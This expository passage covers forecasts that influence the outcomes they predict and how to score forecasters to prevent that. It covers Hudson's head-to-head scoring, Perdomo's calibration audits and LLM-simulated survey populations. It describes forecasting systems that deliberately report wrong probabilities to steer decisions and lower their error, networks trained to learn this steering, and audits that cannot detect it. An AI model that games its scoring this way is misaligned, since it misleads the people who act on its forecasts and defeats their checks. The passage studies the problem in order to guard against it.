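Suppose the project has a 50 percent chance of success with funding and a 25 percent chance without it. If the system reports both numbers correctly, the company funds the project and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the system instead says 20 percent with funding and still says 25 percent without it, the company doesn't fund the project and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers that the 20 percent was wrong, because the project never gets funded. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved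 in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always picks the option with the best forecast.

The company could sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has a chance of being scored. But to guarantee correct forecasts for every action, it would sometimes have to take even terrible actions. Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and score each by how much it beats the other. Suppose one forecasts a 20 percent chance of success with funding and the other forecasts 50 percent. The company follows the more optimistic forecast and funds the project. If 50 percent is correct, the expected errors are 0.34 and 0.25, so the accurate forecaster gains 0.09 and the other loses 0.09. Making the outcome more predictable no longer helps either forecaster, because it lowers both errors equally.

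Hudson proves that when two forecasters are scored against each other, the company makes its best choice whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its answers. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of scoring achieves this. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true chances. If they share a mistaken belief, neither loses anything by repeating it.

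The options also have to be specific. "Fund the project" could mean $50,000 or $5 million, and a forecast for the whole category could still influence the amount. Hudson shows that the company can narrow a long list of options by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so a thousand options take only about ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that advised a simulated decision maker with eight possible actions. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing her choice. Without the head-to-head score, they became very accurate about the actions they had steered her toward, less accurate about the rest, and less useful to her. Both accuracy and usefulness kept improving when the score was used. The score also removed steering that a network had already learned, and did so faster than retraining without any reward for influence. He left tests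 on real-world data for later work.

### Forecasts that pass every test

Even a forecaster that never steers outcomes may be of little use. In the project example, 50 percent is the only forecast that comes true, but it leaves the company with a half-funded project that is as likely to fail as to succeed.

Perdomo shows that an audit may reveal little about whether a forecaster influences the events it predicts. His forecasters satisfy a demanding version of calibration in which predicted and observed frequencies agree within many groups of cases as well as overall. An auditor using the chosen tests also could not tell the real outcomes from random ones drawn from the forecasts. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence on events.

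Yet Perdomo's calibrated forecaster with the largest possible error passes every smooth test of this kind. A smaller error, though, is not necessarily better for the organization. If the event in the same example is a project's success, a forecaster can reach the smallest error by always forecasting 0 percent, which makes almost every project fail, or by always forecasting 100 percent, which makes almost every project succeed. Both strategies get the same score, and an audit of the forecasts doesn't show which outcome the company wants either, so the company has to specify it.

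### Simulated staff and citizens

A company that knew how people would respond to each possible forecast or rule could choose the one with the best result. Some researchers hope to learn these responses from simulated people. They give a language model a description of a person and a situation, ask what the person would do, and repeat this for a whole population. A company might announce a rule requiring four days a week in the office to 1,000 simulated employees and count how many resign.

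Such simulations can reproduce many survey results. In a 2024 preprint, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict 476 effects measured in 70 US survey experiments, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The model did as well on studies unpublished when its training ended, so it had not just memorized the results. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites it as earlier work on forecasting with language models. Also in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 real people using two-hour interviews. The simulations matched participants' answers to a social survey 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

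But predicting what people say in a survey is easier than predicting whether they will quit their jobs. An employee may tell a researcher that she would resign over the office rule and then find that no other employer will let her work from home. Her decision also depends on what her colleagues do and whether managers enforce the rule, and a survey experiment leaves out both.

Benjamin Manning and John Horton came closer to testing predictions of behavior under unfamiliar rules in *General Social Agents* (2025). They used data from a few games to adjust simulated players, then had them predict how people would play 1,500 new games. On average, the simulated players predicted people's first moves better than standard game theory did. First moves resemble the first week under a new policy, before anyone has learned how others respond or found a loophole.

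The Lucas critique applies to what happens after that. Lucas's remedy holds only preferences and technology fixed, but a simulation holds fixed everything the language model has learned about people. That mixes lasting preferences with habits that depend on the current rules. A model trained only on text from the early 1960s would probably have simulated workers who expected low inflation, and it could have made the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment look reliable.

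A company could test a simulation by recording its prediction, introducing the office rule at randomly chosen branches, and counting resignations after a month and after a year. If the prediction was right after a month but wrong after a year, the simulation would have predicted people's first reactions but not how they adapted. The company would also have to try a few rules that the simulation predicted would fail, to find out whether any of them work.
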